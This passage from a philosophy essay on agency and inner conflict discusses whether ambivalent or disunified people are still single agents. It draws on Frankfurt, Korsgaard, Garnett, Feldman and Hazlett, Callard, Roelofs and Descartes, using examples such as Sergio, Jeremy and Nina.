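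Perhaps he can, but taking precautions isn't always a sign of a divided agent. Garnett points out that even a very good person might learn that she will later become morally worse, and act now to limit the harm she will do. Like the woman who gives away her car keys before she gets sleepy, she would plan against her later self because she takes responsibility for what that self will do.

### Is an ambivalent person less of an agent?

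For Frankfurt, an ambivalent person identifies with both sides of a conflict. The unwilling addict isn't ambivalent in this sense, because he is wholly on the side of giving up the drug. Frankfurt called ambivalence "a disease of the will" and thought that a healthy will is wholehearted.

Feldman and Hazlett disagree in *In Defense of Ambivalence*. They describe Sergio, who has been seeing David for a few months. The two cook together and go dancing, but David gets annoyed whenever Sergio wants to discuss what anything means. Part of Sergio may love David, and part of him wants to leave. Feldman and Hazlett argue that if leaving would make Sergio miserably lonely, he is better off staying with mixed feelings than leaving wholeheartedly. They think such cases are too common to count as exceptions.

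Frankfurt could reply that what is good for Sergio needn't make him a better agent. Someone might be happier letting his sister make all his decisions, without becoming a better agent. But Sergio can still act for reasons without settling whether he loves David. He goes dancing on Saturday because he enjoys it and knows that David will be there.

Korsgaard's example of a disunited agent is a student called Jeremy. He sits down to study for an exam but feels restless, so he goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes in, but before he finds it he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking the beer and is in too much pain to study. Korsgaard thinks that someone who follows each impulse like this is almost incapable of effective action.

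In Garnett's slightly altered version of the story, the book is a rare edition that Jeremy has long wanted to give his father, and Jeremy is in love with Neil. Each change of plan is now a sensible response to an unexpected opportunity, though the evening ends just as badly. So Jeremy's failure to get anything done doesn't by itself show that he is disunified. Garnett also suggests that there may be unified and disunified agents, just as there are clever and stupid ones. Unity would then be a good quality in an agent, but something could be an agent without much of it.

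Some conflict may even be reasonable. Chappell mentions the view, associated with Martha Nussbaum and Bernard Williams, that a rational person will sometimes remain torn because the things she values really conflict. Callard describes people who are trying to acquire a new value, such as someone who goes to the opera hoping to learn to love it but keeps looking at her watch. This person neither fully identifies with the love of opera nor rejects it. If she had to be wholehearted before acting, she could never learn to care about anything new.

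Ambivalence can make someone less effective. If Nina accepted the job, withdrew, applied again and did the same with everything else in her life, she would hardly carry out any plans. But she would still be one agent, just one who was bad at acting. To count as two agents, she would need two points of view that each kept to its own plans, and constant wavering is evidence against that.

### Many personas, one mind

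In *You are both one self and many selves*, Roelofs suggests that people who argue about whether we have one self or several may mean different things by "self". A self can be a persona, something that emerges from mental life, such as a personality, a set of values or a continuous stream of memories. It can also be the substrate, whatever makes mental life possible. In the television series *Severance*, employees undergo an operation that stops them from remembering their home lives while at work and their work while at home. We might say that each employee becomes two people, but both depend on the same working brain to form memories. On Roelofs's view, a person may have several conflicting personas but only one substrate in which they conflict. Roelofs recommends that we let the personas coexist democratically.

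This fits many of the cases well. Sergio may be a thoughtful critic in one mood and just want to have fun in another, and both are ways in which his one mind works. It also explains why inner conflict matters so much to us, since the conflicting personas have to keep sharing one mind.

But one substrate doesn't guarantee one agent. A parliament building houses both the government and the opposition, but sharing a building doesn't make them one agent. If Sergio's personas are united only because one brain produces them, their unity is of the same kind. To show that Sergio is one agent, we would also have to show that his personas draw on the same beliefs and that he can weigh their desires together. The substrate may also have parts. If it is a brain, a surgeon can cut it in two, so this kind of unity is not what Descartes meant by a mind without parts.

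### An agent that is one before it acts

According to Descartes, the same mind understands, wants and wills, and it is already one thing before it decides anything, so nobody has to unify the agent. Nina's soul would be just as undivided if she never made up her mind about the job. Since the soul doesn't produce its own unity, Descartes doesn't have to explain how it could do so before it existed.

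Descartes' account does less to explain the unity that interests Korsgaard. The weak souls he described have no parts, but they obey fear and ambition in turn and still need to unify themselves. Jeremy could have a soul without parts and spend his evening the same way. Having no parts would make him one thing that acts, but it would not organize his actions into a plan.

A Cartesian may object that Korsgaard and Rovane have changed the subject, because they explain what it is to act as one, while Descartes wanted to know what does the acting. This objection is largely fair. Korsgaard says that the unity she describes doesn't require a separately existing entity, but she doesn't claim to have proved that there isn't one. Her account does weaken one reason for believing in a simple soul. When Nina deliberates, she seems to herself to be a single thing that stands apart from her desires, but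 she would have to think of herself this way whether a soul or a brain was doing the choosing.

Descartes thought that when we are tempted, an unwelcome desire can oppose us because it comes from the body. Frankfurt agrees that such a desire can be alien to the person who has it, but he locates it in her own mind. It is alien because she rejects it, so he doesn't need two substances to explain why she feels that something is working against her.

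The two approaches differ most clearly about a newborn baby. Descartes would say that the baby already has the whole mind that will one day deliberate. Rovane would say that the baby is not yet a deliberating agent and need not develop into exactly one. Both could be right that the baby feels hunger, since a subject can have feelings before it is an agent that makes decisions.
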